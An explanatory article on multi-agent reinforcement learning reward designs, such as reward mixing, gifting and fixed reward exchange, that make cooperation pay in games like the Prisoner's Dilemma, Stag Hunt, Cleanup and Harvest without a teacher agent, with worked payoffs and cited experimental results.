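# Multi-agent reward designs that require cooperation, without a teacher agent

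## What it means for reward to require cooperation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. An agent trained only on its own reward will help the others when that increases its reward, and exploit them when that increases it more. One remedy is to add an agent that teaches or polices the rest. Other designs put no agent in charge and instead arrange the rewards so that each agent can do well only by acting in ways that benefit the others.

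### Agents, policies and reward

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a mapping from the state of the environment to a probability for each available action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time, usually discounted so that a reward now is worth more than the same reward later. Many methods improve the policy in small steps, without showing the agent the correct action. The agent tries an action, and the training algorithm compares the reward that followed with the expected reward, then makes that action slightly more or less likely.

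With several agents, the next state depends on what all of them do. To any one agent, the others are part of the environment, and they are learning too, so a policy that worked early in training may fail later because a partner has changed. Du and colleagues classify multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards relate. In a team problem, every agent receives the same reward. In a purely competitive problem, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive problem, the environment rewards each agent individually for its own results, and the agents' interests overlap only in part. They give the example of a football team, where players who want only to win will pass to whoever is best placed to score, but if each player is offered a bonus per goal, some will shoot when they ought to pass.

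### Why selfish learners defect

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example of a mixed-motive game in which the players' incentives lead to a bad outcome for both. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice (in the anecdote behind the name, to stay silent or confess). The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are common, and they are the defaults in a software library for such games, according to Axelrod's *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff, and the second is agent B's.

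| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs: temptation (5) for defecting alone, reward (3) for mutual cooperation, punishment (1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff (0) for cooperating alone.

Suppose B cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns A an average of 3q, while defecting earns 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns A 1 + q more, which is at least one point whatever B does and grows as B becomes more cooperative. A training algorithm that follows A's reward will push A towards defection at every stage, and B's algorithm will do the same to B. They end up with 1 point each, though both could have earned 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, a set of policies from which neither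 agent gains by changing its own policy alone, so neither agent's reward pushes it back towards cooperation.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, ran this experiment with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the two learners had one adjustable number, which set its probability of cooperating. The learners trained on their own payoffs for 4,000 rounds and did not reach mutual cooperation.

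A game with this structure is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Du and colleagues also require mutual cooperation to give each player more than taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs above meet this condition, since a player gets 6 points from two rounds of cooperation and 5 from one round as exploiter and one as victim.

### Two tests for the design

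Researchers have no settled name for designs that remove this pull towards defection without a teacher. Two tests pick them out.

1. No agent has the role of teaching, supervising or shaping the others. Call a training setup that passes this test an egalitarian design.
2. Every policy that earns an agent a high reward includes conduct that benefits other agents.

The plain Prisoner's Dilemma passes the first and fails the second, because its highest payoff goes to the player who defects on a cooperator.

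Agents with equal roles can earn unequal rewards. The two prisoners have the same options and the same table of payoffs, but one can get 5 while the other gets nothing. Designers usually measure the sum of all rewards, which is the same whether everyone earns 10 or half the agents earn 20 and the other half earn zero. An egalitarian design can do badly on two alternative measures that Du and colleagues mention: the reward of the worst-off agent and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

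The second test considers an agent's behaviour, whatever its motive. Pro-social behaviour here means any behaviour that raises other agents' reward. An agent that helps only because helping increases its own reward passes the test, as does one that would help anyway, and the two may be impossible to tell apart during training. They could behave differently later, in a situation where helping no longer increases the agent's own reward.

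The word "every" makes the second test hard to meet, and few real setups meet it without qualification. Whether a selfish policy earns a high reward usually depends on what the other agents have learned. For example, defection earns the maximum reward against a partner that always cooperates. It is probably best to treat the test as a matter of degree and to ask which selfish policies still earn high rewards under each design.

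### Three ways to make cooperation necessary

A designer could make reward depend on cooperation between two mining agents in three ways. The mine could contain only ore that takes two miners to dig out. Each miner could dig alone but receive pay that depends on both hauls. Or each miner could have a partner that lends its tools only to those who have lent theirs before. In all three cases, the agents have the same standing. If the designer adds a foreman, a third agent that watches the miners, tells them where to dig and pays a bonus to whoever helps, the miners may well cooperate, but the setup fails the first test because the foreman is a teacher agent.

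A reward can require cooperation because no agent can complete the task alone. In Level-Based Foraging, one of the benchmark games that Du and colleagues describe, agents and items have numerical levels, and a group can pick up an item only if the agents' levels add up to at least the item's. An agent of level 1 gets nothing from a level 3 item without partners. How strict the requirement is depends on what agents can earn in other ways. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such games, includes Coop Mining, in which any agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, while gold takes a group to extract and gives each miner more. Cooperation is necessary only for the highest reward in that game, and selfish agents tend to settle for iron.

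The designer can leave the task unchanged but make each agent's reward depend on the results of others, so that an agent that harms its partner lowers its own reward. The extreme case is a shared reward, where every member receives the same reward, computed from the whole group's results. This removes the motive to exploit other members, but an agent can still free-ride by collecting the group's reward without helping to earn it. If four agents can do the work of five, the fifth can idle and still receive the full reward.

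**Partners who withhold cooperation from the selfish.** The classic example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 30 points and constant defection earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Reciprocity can therefore make constant defection score worse than cooperation without changing the payoffs. But an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32, since no round remains in which to punish it. If both players reason this way about the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) lists further weaknesses: defection can be hard to detect, selfish agents may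 use punishment against cooperators, and endless repetition allows good equilibria but doesn't rule out bad ones. The partners must also have already learned to reciprocate.

Baumann and colleagues added a planning agent to their two learners. It observed each round's choices and handed out bonuses or fines of up to 3 points, which it learned to set by predicting how they would change the learners' next training step. With the planner, both learners cooperated with high probability. At first the planner rewarded cooperation. Once defection had become rare, fining it took fewer points than rewarding cooperation, and the planner stopped giving the bonus. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers the same experiment, reports that after the planner was switched off in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one or both learners went back to defecting because the underlying game was still a dilemma.

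The definition is harder to apply to some setups. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) gives an agent the ability to reward others and trains it to account for how those rewards will change what they learn. This setup falls outside the definition even if every agent has that ability, because each agent is then designed partly to shape the others. A setup also falls outside if only a planner receives the instructions and a worker must follow its commands, even though both receive the same reward. A game in which any agent may penalize any other meets the definition, as long as no agent is assigned that role. Every design has a human designer who chose the rewards, but the first test applies only to agents in the training run, which excludes both the designer and a fixed reward formula.

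### Mixing rewards, and the problem of credit

The simplest such formula blends an agent's own reward with the rewards of the others:

r_i' = (1 − w) r_i + w (average reward of the other agents)

Here r_i is the individual reward of agent i, r_i' is the reward on which agent i trains, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent is selfish at w = 0, and its own reward has no weight at w = 1. With n agents, setting w = (n − 1)/n gives the shared reward, in which every agent's individual reward has weight 1/n. This value of w is 1/2 for two agents and 6/7 for seven. If every agent uses the formula, it redistributes reward among them without changing the total.

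In the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 1/2, an agent that defects against a cooperator trains on the average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5, but would have received 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating gives 2.5 and defecting gives 1. Cooperation is now better in both cases, so the dilemma is gone. A smaller weight may be enough, and Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, developed a way to measure how small it can be in larger games. Their formula uses s = 1 − w, the share an agent keeps. They also describe the sharing as a contract under which agents hand over part of their earnings, whereas a designer who controls the training can impose it.

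Even if shared reward removes the conflict, it makes credit assignment difficult, because it is hard to work out which agent's action, and at which moment, earned the reward. Suppose five agents share one score, and one does useful work while another walks into a wall. The score rises and both receive the same reward, so the training algorithm makes both behaviours more likely. Such errors should average out over many repetitions, but adding agents adds noise. Some agents may also learn to do very little, which the literature calls the lazy agent problem. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) cites this problem as the reason why simply optimising the group's reward is ineffective.

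The problem is worst when the shared reward is also rare. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a reward that stays at zero until all agents have completed their tasks. It then adds a bonus for each agent that completes its own task, in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. Without the bonus, the agents did not learn those policies. Du and colleagues observe that individual reward is easier to learn from but creates games with many bad equilibria. Giving more weight to one kind of reward reduces its counterpart's problem but worsens its own.

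### Cleanup and Harvest

Two simulated games recur throughout this research. In both, agents move about a two-dimensional grid, see only the area around them, and earn 1 point for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river (an aquifer in Hughes and colleagues' version). Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up in the water, and above a certain level they stop appearing. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns nothing directly, and an agent can't harvest while it cleans, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out. Because everyone shares the benefit of cleaning, each agent is tempted to wait in the orchard for others to do it. If all five wait, they all get zero reward. One agent wrote "Let them clean while I harvest" in its notes in *OpenSocialJax*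 (2026), which tests agents in a variant of the game.

Hughes and colleagues found that selfish learners did poorly in Cleanup. When they added a reward term that penalized each of the five agents in the same way for being ahead of the others, the groups did much better, and two agents did most of the cleaning without being assigned to it. Willis and colleagues (2025) illustrate how an agent can learn to clean without any motive to help others. Before training agents together, they trained one alone, in a version scaled down so that a single agent could keep up with the pollution. It learned both to clean and to harvest. When the same policy acts among other agents, its cleaning helps them harvest too.

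The rules vary between versions, which makes scores hard to compare across papers. Willis and colleagues use seven agents, and apples stop growing when pollution reaches 40%. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, so cleaning reduces its reward directly as well as taking time. That version also has a penalty beam, which takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target.

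In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a point at once, but the whole group loses every apple that would have grown there. Cooperating therefore means holding back, whereas in Cleanup it means giving up some of one's own reward to do work for the group. Willis and colleagues added selfish learners to Harvest one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents. They attribute this to the harvester keeping the full value of each apple while the loss of future growth falls on everyone, so the harvester's own part of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

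Many versions of Harvest also give agents a beam, which fines its target in Hughes and colleagues' version and temporarily removes it from play in others. Agents trained with the removal beam can learn to use it on their rivals, and the apples survive because fewer agents are harvesting them. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainable harvests of earlier work to this exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, which can be high whether agents restrain themselves or remove their rivals.

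## Counting a partner's reward in the Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is a two-player game in which cooperating is the best choice for a selfish player if the other player cooperates too. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. As before, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
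|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Stag Hunt, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses by defecting on a cooperator. A player who abandons a partner at the stag drops from 4 points to 3, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to stag alone drops from 2 points to 0. The game isn't strictly a social dilemma, because selfish agents can reach the best outcome and stay there, but they can get stuck on hare if they doubt each other. The highest payoff requires cooperation, though an agent that never cooperates still gets 2 or 3 points.

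### How much confidence cooperation takes

Suppose A expects B to hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag earns A an average of 4p, while hunting hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A selfish player that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will therefore hunt hare.

If A adds B's payoff to its own, the sum is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does, and 4 if both hunt hare. Stag is then worth 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p and hare is worth 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p, so A hunts stag when p exceeds 1/6. The threshold falls because A now counts the 3 points B gets when A hunts stag alone, and the points B loses when A hunts hare while B hunts stag.

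Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, derived the threshold for any weight α on the partner's payoff, with 1 − α on the agent's own (the reward-mixing formula for two agents). Write h for the payoff when both hunt stag, g for hunting stag alone, c for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and m for when both hunt hare:

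p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (2 − 3α)/3, which is 2/3 for a selfish agent (α = 0) and 1/6 at α = 1/2, where both payoffs count equally. At α = 2/3 the threshold reaches zero, and the agent hunts stag whatever it expects its partner to do. Peysakhovich and Lerer used only α = 0 and α = 1/2 in their experiments, because an agent that gives its partner's reward more weight than its own may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair.

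The thresholds determine which equilibrium the agents learn. If both agents start out confident enough in each other to hunt stag, each sees the other do so and becomes more confident. If both start below their thresholds, each sees the other hunt hare and becomes less confident. The starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium are its basin of attraction, so lowering the thresholds enlarges the basin for joint stag hunting.

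Making just one agent pro-social can be enough to get both to hunt stag. Suppose A is pro-social and B is selfish, both start at p = 1/2, and each choice an agent observes moves its expectation by 0.05. At first, A hunts stag and B hunts hare. After four rounds, B's expectation has risen to 0.70, above its threshold of 2/3, while A's has fallen to 0.30, still above its threshold of 1/6. Both hunt stag from the fifth round on. A earns nothing for four rounds and 4 points a round after that, whereas two selfish agents would have kept hunting hare for 2 points each per round. If A revised its expectations much faster than B, A could switch to hare before B switched to stag, and both would then keep hunting hare.

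Earlier researchers had shown that the basin grows when both agents optimise their joint reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that it grows when either agent's α rises, in any game where h > c ≥ m > g. They were considering a developer who controls one agent in a group and wants it to do well. An agent put there to draw the others towards stag comes close to the shaping role that an egalitarian design excludes, although its reward has no term for influencing them.

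### From a table of payoffs to raw pixels

The proof assumes agents that hold explicit beliefs and respond to them. To test whether the result also holds for agents that just learn from reward, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps. Each agent started with a random policy, and they compared pairs with zero, one, and two pro-social agents.

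The simple Stag Hunt gave agents 2 points for hunting together, 1 for foraging and a varying penalty for hunting alone. Making one agent pro-social helped almost as much as making both pro-social, but neither guaranteed success.

With five agents, the outcome depended on which agents played together. In a star-shaped network, where four agents play only with the one in the centre, making the central agent pro-social greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When everyone played with everyone, a single agent had little influence. The worst results came from a "weak-link" game, in which each of five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5, loses some reward for that effort, and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Even five pro-social agents coordinated poorly. The payoff rule may explain this, because extra effort from one agent benefits nobody unless that agent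 alone had the lowest effort. Counting the others' rewards therefore gives an agent no reason to raise its effort before the others do.

Four further games required sequences of moves. Three took place on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, and the fourth was a modified version of the Atari game Pong. (The Harvest here is not the apple game of the same name.)

| Game | Safe choice | Cooperative choice | Risk |
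|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Pick a plant for 1 point | Step on the stag together for 5 points each | Stepping on it alone costs points |
| Harvest | Pick a young plant for 1 point | Let it mature, after which picking it gives both agents 2 points | The other agent picks it young |
| Escalation | Stop early | Step together onto one lit square after another for 1 point each per step | If one agent stops, the other loses points in proportion to the length of the streak |
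| Escalation Pong | Let the ball pass | Keep the rally going for 1 point each per hit | If one agent misses, the other loses points in proportion to the number of hits |

In Pong, the agents learned directly from screen pixels over 380,000 games. Pro-social rewards improved coordination in Pong and in the three grid games, but the effect was weak in the Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest.

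Making one agent pro-social helped in Harvest but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer traced the difference to what agents stumble on while their policies are still random. An agent in Harvest often picks a mature plant by accident, so it can easily learn to wait if its partner waits. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, which tends to run into it while the other is elsewhere. That agent loses points and learns to avoid the stag, even if it is pro-social. When both are pro-social, the other agent also has a reason to help, because its partner's injury lowers its own reward. Hunting together was worthwhile in a version where the stag fled, but the agents never learned to do it because they hardly ever landed on the stag together while exploring at random.

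### When leaving a cooperator pays more

The result for a single pro-social agent depends on h being greater than c, as it is in a Stag Hunt. This means a selfish partner that becomes convinced the other agent will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. Both agents also rank the two equilibria in the same order.

Raising the payoff for hunting hare beside a stag hunter from 3 to 5 turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A pro-social A still prefers stag, because the payoffs sum to 8 rather than 5 if B hunts stag, and to 5 rather than 4 if B hunts hare. But a selfish B gets 5 by leaving A at the stag and only 4 by helping. The more reliably A cooperates, the more B gains from exploiting it, and A ends with 0 points a round. The total is still higher than when both hunt hare (5 rather than 4), so a designer who tracked only the sum would see an improvement. If both agents are pro-social,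 both hunt stag and get 4 each.

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledged this risk and recommended strategies that cooperate only if the partner does. They added that an agent should stay selfish if its partner can't adapt, because the agent would gain nothing by waiting at the stag.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) found this kind of exploitation in a richer game, where two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries without knowing how much the other valued each item. Training rewarded selfish agents for their own share and pro-social agents for both shares combined. When agents could send free-form messages, pro-social pairs reached 99% of the highest possible joint reward and selfish pairs reached 75%. Without communication, the figures were 95% and 77%, so most of the gap came from the reward rather than the messages.

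Cao and colleagues then trained one agent with a mixed community of ten and tested it against the pro-social members. A selfish agent that could identify its partners took 95% to 100% of what it could have gained. A pro-social partner trained on the sum of both agents' rewards has little reason to resist, since it counts the other agent's gain as its own.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned that pro-social rewards can slow learning when an agent has little effect on the others. OpenAI faced this credit assignment problem on a far larger scale in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy each other's base. Its system, OpenAI Five, used a weight called "team spirit" to set how much each hero's reward depended on the team's average (OpenAI, 2018).

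*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) uses the reward-mixing formula with weight τ, except that the average covers all five heroes on a team, including the hero being trained. If one hero earns 10 and the rest earn nothing, then at τ = 0.3 that hero trains on 7.6 and each of the others on 0.6. At τ = 1, all five train on 2. The system also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so heroes shared rewards only with their teammates.

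OpenAI always aimed for full sharing, because only the team can win, but it started with less so that each hero would get a clearer signal while learning to move and fight. Over the ten-month main run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1, and in April 2019 the resulting system beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. In a second, shorter run, the agents reached the same level of skill with τ raised only to 0.8.

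Berner and colleagues compared different weights only in early training. They used a skill rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scores 254. Agents with no sharing learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, while a weight of 0.5 did best at 150 and 175. The researchers expected full sharing to do best later in training but did not test this, so it is unknown how much of the final teamwork came from the weight. OpenAI had also tried drawing the weight at random for each game from four values, which the agents could observe, hoping to produce both selfless and selfish styles of play. This did not seem to help, and OpenAI dropped it after a short trial.

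All five heroes ran copies of a single network, so OpenAI Five is weak evidence about agents that learn separately and have rival interests. Its best-known contribution to reward mixing is tuning the mixing weight to make credit assignment easier, which *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats as central to how the system worked.

### Gifting between selfish agents

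Mixing rewards requires someone who can change what the agents train on. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) considered this a strong assumption and looked for a method that would leave the agents selfish. They adopted gifting, which Lupu and Precup had introduced the year before. Any agent may give away some of its own reward when it moves, but none is assigned to do so. The gift is split equally among the other agents, so the total reward stays the same.

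In this version of the Stag Hunt, an agent can hunt or forage, with or without giving its partner 10 points. A selfish agent has no lasting reason to give, because the same move without the gift always earns it 10 points more. Wang and colleagues proved that in a one-off game, agents give no gifts at equilibrium, and the option to give leaves the equilibria otherwise unchanged. Gifts can therefore matter only during training, before the agents have learned to stop giving.

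Wang and colleagues calculated where learning would lead from a range of starting policies. When agents could give gifts, more of these starting policies led to joint hunting, and larger gifts increased the effect. They attribute this to gifts making up for some of the loss a partner risks by hunting alone.

That explanation seems incomplete. In a one-off game, the partner's gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, so on average it can't make hunting the better choice. The reward the giver loses may matter more. Under the learning rule used in the calculation, a move becomes more likely if it does better than the agent's current average, and faster if the agent already uses it often. Giving away reward lowers that average, so hunting and foraging without a gift both look good by comparison. An agent that already hunts more than it forages can then settle on hunting before the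 risk of hunting alone deters it.

Wang and colleagues also tested deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate each move's value and usually choose the move with the highest estimate. Hunting together earned 2 points and foraging earned 1. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended in joint hunting, next to p*, the confidence a selfish agent needs in order to hunt.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Confidence needed | Without gifting | With gifting |
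|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/4 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 7/8 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 11/12 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous. At the lowest risk it seems to have done slight harm. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the extra moves the agents had to explore, but the difference is small and could be due to chance. Even with gifting, about four runs in five ended in foraging. Larger groups did worse. At the middle level of risk, gifting raised the success rate from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

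A repeated version, in which the agents played ten rounds and saw each other's last move, went from 0.0% to 19.7%. The proof that gifts disappear doesn't cover repeated games, where an agent could learn to cooperate only while its partner keeps giving.

### What later researchers changed

Recent work has looked for ways to enlarge the Stag Hunt's cooperative basin of attraction without sharing reward. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) modifies the learning rule so that each agent accounts for how its partner is learning. On a grid of 441 starting policies, the share that led to joint hunting rose from 27.0% under ordinary policy gradient to 42.6%. This approach leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it gives each agent a reason to steer its partner's learning, which an egalitarian design rules out.

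An agent's attitude to risk can also determine the outcome. In a grid-world Stag Hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents with low risk aversion settled on stag and those with high risk aversion settled on hare. Selfish learners don't always need help to cooperate. In the one-off Stag Hunt of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), where even odds that a partner will hunt stag are enough to justify doing the same, most pairings reached stag. The exception was pairs of AI agents, which ended at hare in one setting.

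## How much reward agents must exchange before cooperation pays

Selfish agents tend to learn to stop giving gifts. A fixed exchange removes that choice by making every agent hand over the same share of its reward. The designer has to set that share. If it is too small, agents still gain more reward by acting selfishly, but making it larger than necessary complicates credit assignment.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to measure how much reward agents must share in a given game. A game's self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. The lower this level, the more of their reward agents must share.

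### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each agent hand a share w of its payoff to the other. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating, since it pays 3w and receives 3w back. By defecting it gets 5(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.4

If B defects, A gets 5w by cooperating, because its own payoff is 0 and B's is 5. By defecting it gets 1. Cooperation is at least as good when

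5w ≥ 1, or w ≥ 0.2

Cooperation is the best choice in both cases only if w is at least 0.4, which means each agent keeps at most 60% of its own reward. The payoffs at exactly 0.4 are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A now gets the same reward whether or not it cooperates, and any larger w makes cooperation strictly better. When both cooperate, the exchange doesn't change either agent's total, because each gives 1.2 points and receives 1.2.

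The threshold is higher when B cooperates because A gives up more by helping a cooperator, and B gains less. Helping a cooperator lowers A's payoff by 2 points and raises B's by 3, while helping a defector lowers A's by 1 and raises B's by 4.

When w is between the two thresholds, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. At w = 0.3, for example, if A's partner cooperates, A gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its partner defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. Training could therefore settle on one agent that always defects and one that always cooperates. Their combined reward would be 5 a round, up from 2 when both defect, but the defector would get 3.5 and the cooperator 1.5.

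This is one reason to require that cooperation be the best choice against every partner, not just part of some equilibrium. Willis and colleagues also count a game as a social dilemma only if each agent's cooperation raises the total reward, whatever the others do. Under that condition, full sharing always works, so the level can't fall below 1/n in a game with n agents. The Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 doesn't meet the condition, because an agent that switches to stag while its partner hunts hare lowers the total from 4 to 3.

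### Who must pay whom

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues used, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 3. With two agents, each can keep 75%. To extend the game to n agents, they split the 3 points equally among the others. A cooperating agent gets back only a small part of the benefit it creates, because it holds only a small stake in each recipient. If c is the benefit and d the cost, the most it can keep is

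c / (c + d(n − 1))

With c = 3 and d = 1, that is 60% for three agents, 33% for seven and 10% for 28.

Equal exchange can be wasteful when agents affect only some of the others. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next. Under equal exchange, seven agents could keep only 33% of their own reward, because most of what they give away goes to agents that do nothing for them. If each agent instead gives only to the one that helps it, everyone can keep 75%, however large the ring. In another ring, cooperation benefits everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance. Agents in this ring need to give reward only to their two nearest neighbours, and can keep at least 43% even in very large groups.

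Willis and colleagues call the best result from such tailored transfers the general self-interest level. To compute it, they use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to choose the share that each agent gives to every other. The program maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps, on condition that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others choose. The number of combinations of the others' choices doubles with each extra agent. On an ordinary laptop, the calculation took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for 17.

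Agents can divide the total reward in different ways and still make cooperation worthwhile. In one game, a "tycoon" plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with six other agents at once, and the six don't play each other. If everyone cooperates, the tycoon earns 18 points and each of the others earns 3. The tycoon can keep a third of its reward and must pay a ninth to each of the six. The six can also keep a third each but need to pay the tycoon only a ninth, so the remaining five ninths of their reward could go to any other agent. If it all goes to the tycoon, the payments cancel out, leaving the tycoon with 18 and the others with 3 each. If the six instead divide it equally among themselves, every agent pays every other agent the same share of its reward, and the tycoon gets 8 and the others about 4.7 each. Cooperation is the best choice for every agent in both cases.

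When agents' earnings differ, one may have to give up more than its partner needs to be persuaded to cooperate. In a two-player example, one agent's payoffs are three times the other's, so mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. For both to cooperate, neither can keep more than half of its own reward. An eighteenth of the richer agent's reward is enough to make the poorer one cooperate, but the richer agent would defect unless it also gave up the rest of its half. If the poorer agent receives that whole half, both finish with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest paying the surplus to an imaginary player, "the lawyer", which redistributes it by an agreed formula among those who cooperated. Here the surplus is 4 points, and splitting it equally would leave the agents with 8 and 4.

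Equal exchange also leaves open how agents should divide labour. In a three-player game where the total reward is highest if exactly two agents cooperate, equal exchange can make each such arrangement an equilibrium, but the agents still have to work out which of them should defect. Unequal payments can assign that role in advance. Without payments, the defector would earn 4 points and the two cooperators 1.5 each. Under the arrangement Willis and colleagues computed, the defector gets about 1.1 and the cooperators about 3 each.

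### Estimating the level in longer games

Agents in Cleanup or Harvest make thousands of moves and can cooperate to different degrees, so their choices can't be listed in a short table and checked. In 2025, Willis and colleagues therefore estimated the required level of exchange by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are versions of Harvest and Cleanup for seven agents, and Externality Mushrooms is for five.

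The experiments began with groups trained on individual reward alone, on the theory that agents with selfish habits are hard to change. The share of reward each agent kept then fell in nine stages, down to full sharing, with 18 million game steps of training at each stage. In the seven-agent games, the kept share fell from 77% to 14%. The estimate is the largest kept share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. The procedure was repeated with five random starting points.

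The table gives the average total reward near the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 ± 231 | |
| 33% | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 29% | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 25% | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 22% | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 18% | | 4,313 ± 504 |

The most reward an agent can keep while cooperation still pays is an estimated 29% to 33% in Commons Harvest and 25% to 29% in Clean Up. Agents must give away roughly 70% to 75% of their reward, compared with 86% under full sharing. An agent that keeps 29% still values its own apple two and a half times as much as another agent's.

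The difference between the two games is less certain than it appears from the ranges. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1, and the Clean Up result at 29% had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would fall in the same range. Each step also continued from the policies learned in the previous one, so the groups that kept less had trained for longer.

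In a second experiment that helps with that last problem, Willis and colleagues took agents that had learned each game alone and trained them together at a single fixed rate of reward exchange. Groups at the estimated level learned to cooperate and did better than groups with full sharing, perhaps because the agents' own actions had more effect on their rewards. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level cooperated too, but learned to more slowly. The estimate seems to measure how much exchange it takes to break selfish habits, and agents without those habits may need less.

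A group can reach this level and still play badly. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven agents did together, even when the seven shared all their rewards. All seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in a corner and let the seventh harvest as it had learned to alone. The method finds the level of sharing at which these learners do about as well as they ever do, but their results can still be far below what the game allows.

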